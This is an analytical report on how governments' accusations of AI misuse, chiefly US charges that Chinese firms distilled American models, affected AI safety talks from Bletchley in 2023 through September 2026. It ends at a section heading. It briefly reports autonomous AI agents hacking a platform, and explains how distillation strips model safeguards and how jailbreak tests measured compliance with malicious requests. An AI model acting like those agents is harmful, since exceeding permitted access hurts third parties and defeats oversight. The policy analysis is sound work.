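# How accusations of AI misuse between states affect cooperative AI safety dialogue

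## What counts as an accusation, what counts as a safety dialogue, and how to judge the effect of one on the other

States accuse each other of misusing AI while negotiating over its dangers. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese AI firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Less than three weeks later, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks on AI and to open a line for warning each other of incidents.

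The dates alone don't show whether the accusation did no harm or kept the two sides from agreeing on something firmer. Older cases, from cyber espionage to Soviet biological weapons, raise the same difficulty. To judge any of these cases, we need to agree on what counts as an accusation, which talks count as safety dialogue, and what damage to those talks would look like.

### Accusations and their evidence

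An accusation of AI misuse is a public claim by a government that another state, or that state's firms, wrongfully used or gained access to AI. A company's claim counts once a government takes it up, because a foreign ministry can ignore a company's complaint about its customers more easily than a charge from another government. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, said that Chinese firms had copied their models on a large scale. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made much the same charge for the White House, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

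Plenty of hostile language falls outside the definition. Beijing has charged Washington with suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry," according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), but that is a complaint about industrial policy. Chinese officials also doubt that the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint, but this criticizes the rules without claiming that anyone broke them. The definition also excludes accidents. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Safety talks exist to deal with such events and can discuss them without one government accusing another.

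The accusations that do count differ in the act alleged and the rule allegedly broken. Some concern taking capabilities from a rival's models, usually by distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A weaker model can gain some of a stronger one's skill this way at a fraction of the cost. The technique is common, and CyberInsider calls it legitimate, but disputes arise when a developer distills someone else's model against the owner's terms of use. Lawfare reported that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The rule allegedly broken in such cases is a private contract. No treaty forbids distillation, so the accuser has no treaty body to complain to and tends to resort to penalties of its own.

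Other accusations concern the use of AI to attack, most often to break into computer networks. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese developers release many of their models as open source, which anyone can download and run, so a remark about Chinese models is a much weaker charge than one about Chinese hackers and does not by itself accuse the Chinese state.

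The remaining accusations concern war and surveillance, for example that an army let software choose targets with too little human judgment, or that a state used AI to track a minority. Existing law covers some of this conduct, but rules written for AI are few and new. According to Bessent, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Even an informal understanding like this changes later disputes, because an accuser can point to something the other side accepted.

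All of these accusations depend on attribution, the finding, secret or published, that a particular state or group carried out an act. Investigators typically trace a pattern of traffic to a set of accounts, then the accounts to a company or hacking group, and then that company or group to a government. Any one of these links can be wrong even if the others are right. In their September advisory, the US agencies wrote that the Chinese firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Being aware of an act is much less than ordering or funding it, and the agencies called even awareness only likely. China called the charge groundless. Governments tend to withhold their best evidence to protect its sources, which makes such accusations easier to deny.

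### Which talks count

A safety dialogue means official talks between governments on reducing dangers from AI that both face, such as accidents, loss of human control or misuse by third parties. Talks on tariffs or chip sales do not qualify, though the two kinds of talks can be hard to separate in practice. The US and Chinese teams held their September 2026 exchange on AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When AI talks share a weekend and a set of officials with a trade negotiation, they can collapse if the negotiation does, regardless of what anyone has said about AI.

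The agreement that followed set up talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and that Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official wordings, which otherwise nearly match.

Governments communicate in several ways, and an accusation may affect each differently. Leaders meet to decide that talks will happen and set their direction, but leave most of the detail to others. Lower-ranking officials with a mandate to speak for their governments then conduct the official dialogue. An incident channel has a narrower purpose. It is a designated line of communication through which one government warns or questions another about a dangerous event. When the United States and China agreed to set one up, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"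 dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. A Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue in November will discuss"), lists more open questions, including how fast a government must report an incident, what it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. Even when a channel exists, the other side may not answer. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

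In arms control, a compliance commission is a standing body, created by a treaty, in which the parties raise alleged violations in private. The US-China agreement on AI has no such commission, so a government that suspects the other of misuse has to raise the matter in general diplomacy or in public. Unofficial dialogue, often called Track 2, brings together scholars, former officials or company staff who do not speak for their governments. These meetings cannot commit anyone and can continue when official ones stop, so the fact that they continue is little evidence of whether an accusation has hurt the official talks.

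Any of these contacts may produce a confidence-building measure, which is a modest agreed step, such as notification or data exchange, that makes either side less likely to misread the other. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents could be one such measure and was easily achievable, but doubted whether the two governments would use it effectively.

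The two sides may also want different things from the same talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that at their earlier AI talks, China saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past talks on climate, while the United States treated it as a specialized channel for managing risk. If that is right, the two governments should react differently to a quarrel, because China would have a reason to withhold talks it values as a sign of good relations, while the United States would have a reason to continue talks it values as protection against accidents.

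### Five outcomes

Talks that follow an accusation can go one of five ways.

- Continued: the talks go ahead with much the same agenda and the same rank of officials.
- Narrowed: they go ahead, but on fewer subjects, at a lower rank or with less exchanged.
- Postponed: one meeting moves to a later date and the talks themselves stand.
- Suspended: a government announces a halt and leaves open a return.
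- Ended: the talks stop and neither side plans to resume them, whether or not anyone says so.

Suspension is fairly easy to spot because a government announces it. Narrowing is the hardest of the five to establish because it requires knowing what the agenda would otherwise have been. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that sensitive subjects such as distillation could wait for later meetings. The talks narrowed if negotiators had planned to discuss distillation in September and dropped it after the advisory, but not if they had never planned to and were starting with easier subjects, as new talks often do.

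A dialogue can also end quietly. The first US-China dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva in 2024, did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. The accusations being made at the time were probably not the reason the talks stopped, though the timing alone could suggest that they were.

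### How an accusation could act on talks

The effect of an accusation on safety talks depends largely on whether governments practice linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. The opposite is separation of issues, which means continuing talks on one issue whatever happens on another. Bessent argued for separation in November 2026. In the same interview in which he complained about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks, he said that the understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition." That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Even if Washington declares chips and safety unrelated, Beijing can still link them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the relationship between the dialogue and chip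 export controls among the questions the two sides still have to address.

An accusation might harm talks by reducing trust. Chen expects substance "only after mutual trust is built," and a public charge of theft presumably delays that. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagrees, at least about the alert system, which Sun thinks requires no strategic trust because it rests on vulnerabilities that both countries share. Both may be right, since a telephone line requires little trust and other kinds of cooperation require more. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models, and this requires more trust because the methods may reveal what a country's models can do. A loss of trust should therefore narrow the talks before it ends them.

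Accusations also affect dialogue through domestic politics. A leader who has just told voters that a rival steals American technology is hurt politically by sitting down with that rival, even if the charge is not well proved. ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes an analyst named Qian, who observed that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not," push Americans to see competition with China as a question of national security. Accusations reduce what Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, calls "political space." Before the September summit, she told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that Trump and Xi mainly needed to create that space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

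The accused state may also be reacting to a penalty rather than to the accusation itself. Accusations often come with sanctions, indictments or export controls, or the threat of them. After its April accusation, for example, the White House was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable for distillation. A government that cannot easily retaliate in kind can still cancel a meeting, with little short-term harm to itself. In such a case it would be a mistake to blame the accusation itself, because the same accusation without a penalty might have led only to an angry press conference.

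Finally, an accusation can give states a new reason to talk. A state that accuses another of AI-assisted attacks also admits that it is vulnerable to them, and it may want a way to ask questions before the next attack escalates. This effect is plausible but hard to document, because alarm about the technology itself also pushes states to talk. Weeks after the April accusation, US and Chinese officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes this to shared alarm over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, rather than to anything either government had said about the other.

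### Four questions, and the problem of cause

Comparing cases as different as a distillation advisory and a missile treaty dispute takes a fixed set of questions:

1. What did the accuser allege, and on what proof?
2. What demand or penalty came with the accusation?
3. What happened to the talks?
4. What else could explain that outcome?

Judging the effect of accusations on dialogue is the hardest of these questions, partly because there are so few cases. Official US-China talks on AI date only from 2024. Older disputes over cyberattacks and weapons add cases, but they involved other technologies and sometimes other countries, so a pattern across ten or so of them is suggestive at best, and one surprising case can overturn it. The sample may also be skewed, because governments choose when to accuse, and the accusations they withhold leave no public record. If officials hold back whenever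 talks look fragile, the recorded accusations will come disproportionately from periods when talks were sturdy enough to survive them, and accusations will seem less harmful to talks than they are.

Several possible causes also tend to occur at the same time. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the relationship. If the AI talks had collapsed that month, any of these could have been the cause, with or without the distillation dispute. Secrecy makes the cause even harder to identify, because public records include the accusation but often omit the private message that softened it or the private warning that came months earlier.

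Timing also makes cause and effect hard to judge. The April accusation came weeks before a summit in Beijing, and the September one about two weeks before a summit in Washington. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to launch government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, so the September advisory cannot have first prompted them. It may have been a bargaining move, a way to reassure skeptics at home before a deal, or a document that was ready that week. If summits prompt governments both to make accusations and to reach agreements, accusations and agreements will often appear together without either causing the other.

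Some evidence shows why talks stopped better than the order of dates does. A government that halts AI talks but continues trade and military talks is probably reacting to something about AI. If it halts all talks, the cause is probably the wider relationship. A halt that starts within days of a penalty and ends when the penalty does suggests retaliation. Governments that suspend talks usually give a reason, and that reason deserves weight, but a government that already wanted to leave will cite whichever grievance sounds most convincing.

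## The first government AI talks with China: Bletchley in 2023 and Geneva in 2024

The first international summit on AI safety took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Britain invited China during a spying scandal. Six months later, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first bilateral talks on AI. The accusations surrounding Bletchley concerned espionage rather than AI, so that case mainly shows how other disputes between governments affect AI talks. In Geneva, the United States complained directly about China's misuse of AI.

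### Bletchley Park and the spying allegations

On September 10, 2023, about seven weeks before the summit, The Sunday Times reported that police had arrested two men, one of them a researcher in Parliament, on suspicion of spying for China. The Speaker of the House of Commons confirmed the next day that the arrests were made in March, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2023). The researcher denied the allegations. Prosecutors charged both men in April 2024 but dropped the case in September 2025, before trial.

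The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, called the allegations serious but declined to discuss a live investigation. In Hansard's *Security Update Debate* (2023), he listed measures the government had already taken against Chinese influence, such as banning Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. The government announced no new penalty.

That same afternoon the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the Commons about a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. According to Hansard (2023), he had told Li that actions undermining British democracy were "completely unacceptable." A few questions later, Sunak endorsed global cooperation on AI safety because the technology "does not respect national borders." He thus treated the protest and cooperation on AI safety as separate issues within the same parliamentary session.

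Many in Sunak's Conservative Party wanted the government to link the two issues instead. Some of its MPs demanded that the government formally classify China as a threat, and Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, wanted China kept out of the summit. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation anyway on September 19. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*.

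Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, then wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. In her letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she accused Beijing of seeing AI as "a means of state control." She also argued that nobody should expect China to honor any agreement made at such a summit, The Independent reported. But Truss no longer spoke for the government, so her letter was not an accusation by one state against another.

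In Parliament, much of the criticism was about China policy in general. Hansard's *Long-Term Strategic Challenges Posed by China* (2023) records a House of Lords debate on October 19 in which Lord Alton, whom Beijing has sanctioned, attacked ministers for seeking trade deals with a government accused of genocide. Alton also said he had warned more than 25 times about Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras used in Xinjiang, where China has detained and persecuted Uighurs. Lord Collins, speaking for the Labour opposition, raised the use of AI in fake news aimed at Labour's leader but did not attribute it to China.

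Earl Howe had opened the debate for the government by saying it would protect national security, align with allies and engage China where that served British interests. He cited the summit as an example of engagement and said the dangers of AI required global cooperation "even if we do not share the same values." The day before, Britain had led a joint statement at the United Nations condemning China's conduct in Xinjiang, so ministers evidently thought they could criticise China and still work with it on AI. A week after the debate, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage every leading AI power.

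### What China attended and what it signed

China attended only part of the summit. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare it as Sunak's representative, explained the arrangements to MPs on November 8, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). China took part fully on the first day, when delegates discussed how to identify and reduce risks. On the second day, ministers from all 28 countries, including China, met under Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and agreed to commission a scientific report on the state of AI. Sunak meanwhile chaired a separate session for "like-minded" countries and AI companies, to which China was not invited.

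The closed session produced the summit's most concrete agreement. Leading AI developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release for the most extreme risks, such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack or plan a biological attack. The Bletchley Declaration, which China did sign, contained no commitment that specific. Clifford said its drafters had to keep it "relatively high-level," but it was the first joint statement on the risks of the most advanced AI that both the United States and China had signed.

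The reasons Clifford gave the committee explain China's exclusion from the second session better than the spying row does, since they would have applied without any arrests. He said that the exclusion reflected no disagreement with China and that the organizers had settled the arrangement early. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, he said, Western ones did not serve customers in China, and the tests were intrusive enough to require countries with a history of security cooperation. The last reason reflects distrust, but that distrust long predated the arrests. Some doubt remains, because Clifford was defending a summit that had just finished and was unlikely to volunteer that a scandal had shaped the guest list. Beijing's exclusion from part of the summit was also a public issue within days of the scandal. On September 18, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit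 without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, blamed "anti-China forces" in London for souring relations.

The decision seems to have done Sunak little political harm at home. Shortly after the summit, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the prime minister had survived the controversy. Donelan told the Commons that MPs had "understandably questioned" the invitation, then made China's signature central to the government's case that the summit had succeeded. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records her listing the skeptics' predictions that China would not come, would not sign and would not continue to collaborate.

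### Britain's hacking accusation and the Seoul summit

Collaboration soon faced a harder test. On March 25, 2024, the British government publicly accused Chinese state-affiliated hackers of breaking into the Electoral Commission, which holds the details of tens of millions of voters, and, in a separate campaign, of probing the email accounts of members of Parliament, most of them critics of Beijing. This accusation was much firmer than the earlier spying allegations, because the government itself made it and named the state behind the acts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged Chinese responsibility "highly likely" in the first case and "almost certain" in the second. Britain imposed sanctions on two people and a company. China denied the accusations. Like the arrests, the accusation concerned espionage, and the government did not allege that the hackers had used AI.

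Less than two months later, Britain and South Korea hosted the follow-up to Bletchley. The British government reported on it to Parliament in a statement, *AI Seoul Summit* (Hansard, 2024). Clifford had expected China to attend, and Chinese officials did take part in the ministers' session. Twenty-seven countries signed the ministers' statement there, but China did not.

China's willingness to sign seems to have depended more on the content of each text than on its quarrel with Britain over the hacking accusation. South Korea also hosted the summit where China did not sign, the text was new, and China prefers to negotiate AI rules at the United Nations, where developing countries have more weight. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration, but China signed it, even though Britain had not withdrawn its accusation or its sanctions.

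### The meeting in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, and agreed that US and Chinese government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts' meeting took six months to arrange. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) quoted a US official who, before the meeting, expected an exchange of views without "any particular deliverables" and no joint statement.

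The two governments described the agenda differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) listed one subject, how the two governments understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's list, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), was longer and covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern." The last item was broad enough for the United States to raise almost any issue, and for China to raise American limits on its access to advanced chips.

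Two technology officials led the American delegation on May 14: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, a diplomat who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry.

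### Two statements about one meeting

Each government issued its own account after the meeting. The table shows the American text beside the English version of the Chinese text, as reported in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
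| Global rules | Build consensus around safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations as "main channel" |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Commitment | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed |

In its text, each government set out its own approach, stated its complaint in one sentence, and supported further contact in the next. The US complaint was about misuse and China's was about US restrictions, and neither text mentioned the other government's complaint.

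The American complaint barely meets the definition of an accusation of AI misuse. It came from a government and named China, but it described no act and offered no evidence. The White House could have meant surveillance, disinformation, military use or all three. The phrase "including by the PRC" also softens the charge by making China one offender among others. The statement attached no demand or new penalty, and China could leave it unanswered without conceding anything.

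China's complaint was about trade and technology policy, not AI misuse. English versions differ in how strong the complaint sounds. In CGTN's version, China made clear its "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression," while Geopolitechs translated the same passage as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure." The Chinese verb, *daya*, can mean either "repress" or "pressure," and the adjective translated as "solemn" or "stern" is standard in Chinese diplomatic protests. The passage therefore reads more as a routine objection than as a threat to leave the talks.

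The Chinese version ends by saying that both sides recommitted themselves to carrying out what their presidents had agreed. In its closing sentence, the White House spoke only for the United States and described the contacts as part of "responsibly managing competition." China called the event the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implies a second, while the White House called it talks. Neither government's text included a date for another round. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that both governments were satisfied with the opportunity to talk but had reached no decisions.

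### Why no second round followed

Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of talks. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), confirms that the two governments held no official AI talks in the two years after Geneva. Neither government had announced a suspension, and they did not agree to resume talks until May 2026, under Donald Trump.

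The accusation of misuse is a poor explanation for the lack of a second round. China heard the accusation at the Geneva meeting and still described the meeting as constructive. In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry listed a second round of AI talks as a planned next step. It would have had no reason to do so if China had abandoned the talks over the accusation. The two countries also kept cooperating on AI elsewhere. In July the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI with American support, and in November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

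Export controls are a more plausible explanation for the lack of further meetings, because they were what China complained about. Washington had justified its chip controls partly by what it said China's military would do with AI, so the controls implied an accusation as well as imposing a heavy penalty. But the United States tightened them in October 2023, a month before Xi agreed to the talks, and China still came to Geneva. The next large tightening came in December 2024, too late to explain why the officials had not met during the summer and autumn. The controls probably made China less willing to offer anything of substance, though there is little sign that they stopped it from meeting.

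The mismatched delegations may have had a similar effect. Technology specialists led the American side and a specialist in relations with America led the Chinese side, which fits the view that China valued the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship. With different purposes, the two sides could easily have spent the day reading out positions. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research institute, considers technology talks with China heavy on process and light on substance. This could explain why Geneva produced so little, but governments often hold unproductive meetings, and China was still planning another in August.

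Of the possible causes, the US election fits the dates best. The first round had taken six months to prepare. At the same pace, a second would have fallen in mid-November 2024, about a week after Trump won. From then on, Biden's officials could make no promises that would last beyond January, and China had good reason to wait for their successors. The Fudan paper says the second round had been scheduled but did not begin as planned after Trump returned to office. It gives no cause, so the case for the election rests on timing and the weakness of the other explanations. The election explains the end of the dialogue better than it explains the delay before November, which preparation alone could account for. If the new administration had wanted the talks, it could have revived them early in 2025, whatever its predecessor had said about misuse, but it did not.

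## The distillation accusations and the US-China AI talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI after a gap of more than two years. During the same months, American companies and then American officials accused Chinese developers of copying US models through distillation. The accusations grew more specific and the treasury secretary threatened sanctions, but the talks still began roughly when officials had planned.

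| Date in 2026 | Accusations and penalties | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers | |
| April 23 | White House memorandum alleges "industrial-scale" distillation | |
| May | | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start AI talks |
| July | US officials accuse Moonshot AI; Bessent threatens sanctions | |
| September 8 | Three US agencies name six Chinese firms | |
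| September 20 | | Bessent and a Chinese vice premier discuss AI in New York |
| September 25–26 | | Both governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 16 | US tightens its chip restrictions | |
| November 19 | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Company complaints become a government charge

American officials had complained of distillation before. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivaled OpenAI's best, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he published none of it. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee on China that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. Later that month Anthropic said it had traced 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese labs. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, some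 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

This many exchanges could make a real difference to a model. In early 2025 DeepSeek described using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own model R1, to teach smaller models to reason. Distilling one's own model doesn't violate anyone's terms of use. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax and Moonshot had each collected several times as many exchanges from Claude. Anthropic attributed far fewer to DeepSeek, although American complaints had centered on DeepSeek until then.

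A count of exchanges doesn't show what a company did with them, since Chinese developers might also query Claude to compare it with their own models or to write code. Anthropic said the prompts differed from ordinary use in their volume, structure and focus on a few valuable skills. But Anthropic holds the records that would confirm this, and it cited its findings as a reason for tighter controls on chip exports, a policy it had long favored. That interest doesn't make the count wrong, but outsiders have had to take it largely on trust.

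On April 23 Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, turned the companies' complaint into a government accusation. He sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios called the culprits "China-backed" in its opening sentence, which implies state support, and "mostly China-based" a few lines later, which describes only where they work. A government that wants to keep talking can accept the second description much more easily.

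Kratsios promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies and to help them build defenses, neither of which does China much harm. He made no demand of Beijing. He also played down what the copying achieved, writing that distilled models appear to match American ones but that companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results. If he was right, the harm to American companies was smaller than the phrase "industrial-scale" suggests.

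### How a copied model can lose its safeguards

Kratsios also wrote that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails. This claim matters for diplomacy because it turns a complaint about theft into one about safety, which concerns both countries.

A developer usually trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs that screen questions and answers, and watches accounts for signs of abuse. Distillation copies only what the model writes, so the screening programs and account checks stay with the original developer. Refusals could carry over if the copying company collected enough of them, but a company that wants a model that is better at programming or math collects programs and proofs. Its new model can then learn those skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests. If the company also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves,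 anyone can run it on their own computers without being monitored.

American accusers have disagreed about which guardrails are at stake. In February Anthropic warned that copied models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, which both governments have reason to fear. In the passage Axios quoted, Kratsios was concerned with guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking," the language of the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI." Beijing is unlikely to see a lack of American-style neutrality as a shared danger, so only Anthropic's version of the claim could easily go on a joint agenda.

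Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have weak safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, reported in September 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. But the test can't show that distillation caused this. A developer that trains its own model from scratch and spends little on safety would get the same result, and one that distills can add safety training afterward. Kratsios had good reason to write that distillation can remove safeguards, but it is much less clear whether it did so in the models he was complaining about.

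The two complaints also have different remedies. A government that complains of theft wants the copying to stop, but China can't agree to stop something it says never happened. If the complaint is about missing safeguards, the government can propose that developers on both sides test their models before release, which China can accept without admitting anything.

### The Beijing summit and the threat of sanctions

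Axios wrote that the April memorandum could complicate Trump's visit to Beijing the following month. The visit went ahead, and Trump and Xi agreed there to begin government talks on AI. The memorandum, the first formal accusation, therefore did not prevent the agreement to talk, although it could have affected the terms in ways that neither government has disclosed.

In July, the US government for the first time accused a specific company of copying a specific model to make a specific product. US officials said that Moonshot had distilled its model Kimi K3 from Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, Kratsios said that Moonshot had tried to steal proprietary functions from Fable.

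Such a charge is easier to test than a general one, but not easy to prove. Investigators can check whether the suspected copy's answers resemble the original's too closely to be chance, including its mistakes and phrasing. But a resemblance may have an innocent source, because models also learn from the public internet, which now contains a great deal of text by American models. Records of who queried Fable, how often and about what would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic holds these too.

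Bessent then threatened sanctions. His department, the Treasury, administers most US financial sanctions, which typically freeze a company's assets under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with it. Sanctions would do far more damage than a memorandum to an AI company that wants foreign investors and customers. Some analysts warned that the talks agreed in May could collapse before they began.

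The Treasury does not appear to have carried out the threat. Z.AI, one of the firms later named in the September advisory, had been on a Commerce Department export blacklist since January 2025, but for allegedly helping to modernize China's military. Because Moonshot was apparently never sanctioned, nobody knows whether China would have held talks with a government that had just sanctioned one of its leading AI companies. Analysts who expected the talks to collapse may have been wrong only in assuming that Washington would impose the sanctions.

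Bessent was also preparing to lead the American side in the talks. This may have made his threat more useful as leverage, since he could withdraw it himself. It may equally have made him reluctant to act on it, because sanctions could have ended the talks.

### The September advisory and the New York talks

On September 4 Reuters reported that the two governments were planning to discuss AI safety in mid-September, with Bessent leading the US side. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 (Huaqiao Wang) repeated the report in *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026) ("Will China and the US soon hold an AI dialogue? The Foreign Ministry responds"). When journalists asked about the plan on September 7, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

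The next day the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024. The agencies listed versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as targets, so the accusation now covered the products of all the leading American developers.

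The billions of tokens at issue are a small share of the text used to train a large model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, on nearly 15 trillion tokens, and ten billion would be less than a thousandth of that. Chinese developers evidently did not get most of their models' knowledge by querying American models. But the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions, take far less text, and a few billion well-chosen tokens there could save a company a great deal of time and money. The figure is consistent with the claim that the firms took a valuable shortcut, but it does not support the stronger claim that their models are mere copies.

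The advisory is firmer evidence than the company reports in one respect, since three agencies with their own intelligence signed it. It is weakest on the role of the Chinese government, which the agencies thought was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Readers cannot tell whether the agencies learned this from intercepted messages, which would be strong evidence, or only inferred it from how closely Beijing supervises its large technology companies.

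The agencies also did not attach a penalty. According to Defense One's summary, they recommended that American developers improve their detection of distillation, alter their models' responses to it and share intelligence with one another. Advocacy groups wanted the White House to do more to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

China called the charge groundless. Its officials have tended to reject such accusations and call for cooperation on AI in the same statement. The denial defends Chinese companies to a domestic audience, and the call for cooperation signals to Washington that Beijing does not intend to leave the talks. Neither is much evidence of whether the companies did what the agencies alleged. China did not offer another explanation for the traffic, though it would have had difficulty rebutting records held by American companies.

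Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade with the United States, in New York on the weekend of September 19 and 20, less than two weeks after the advisory. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI countries to be more open with each other. China's official news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

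This timing is the best evidence that the advisory did little immediate harm. Officials had planned the talks for mid-September before the advisory appeared, and they held them within days of that target. If China had wanted to protest, it could easily have postponed the AI discussion while still discussing trade.

The format leaves a little room for doubt. Reuters had described the planned event as the first formal meeting of Trump's second term devoted to AI, but the talks were held as part of a trade negotiation. He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, called them the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments may have moved a planned separate meeting into the trade round after the advisory, which would count as narrowing. More likely, they had planned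 this from the start, because Bessent was already in charge of both the AI and trade talks.

### What the two governments agreed in September

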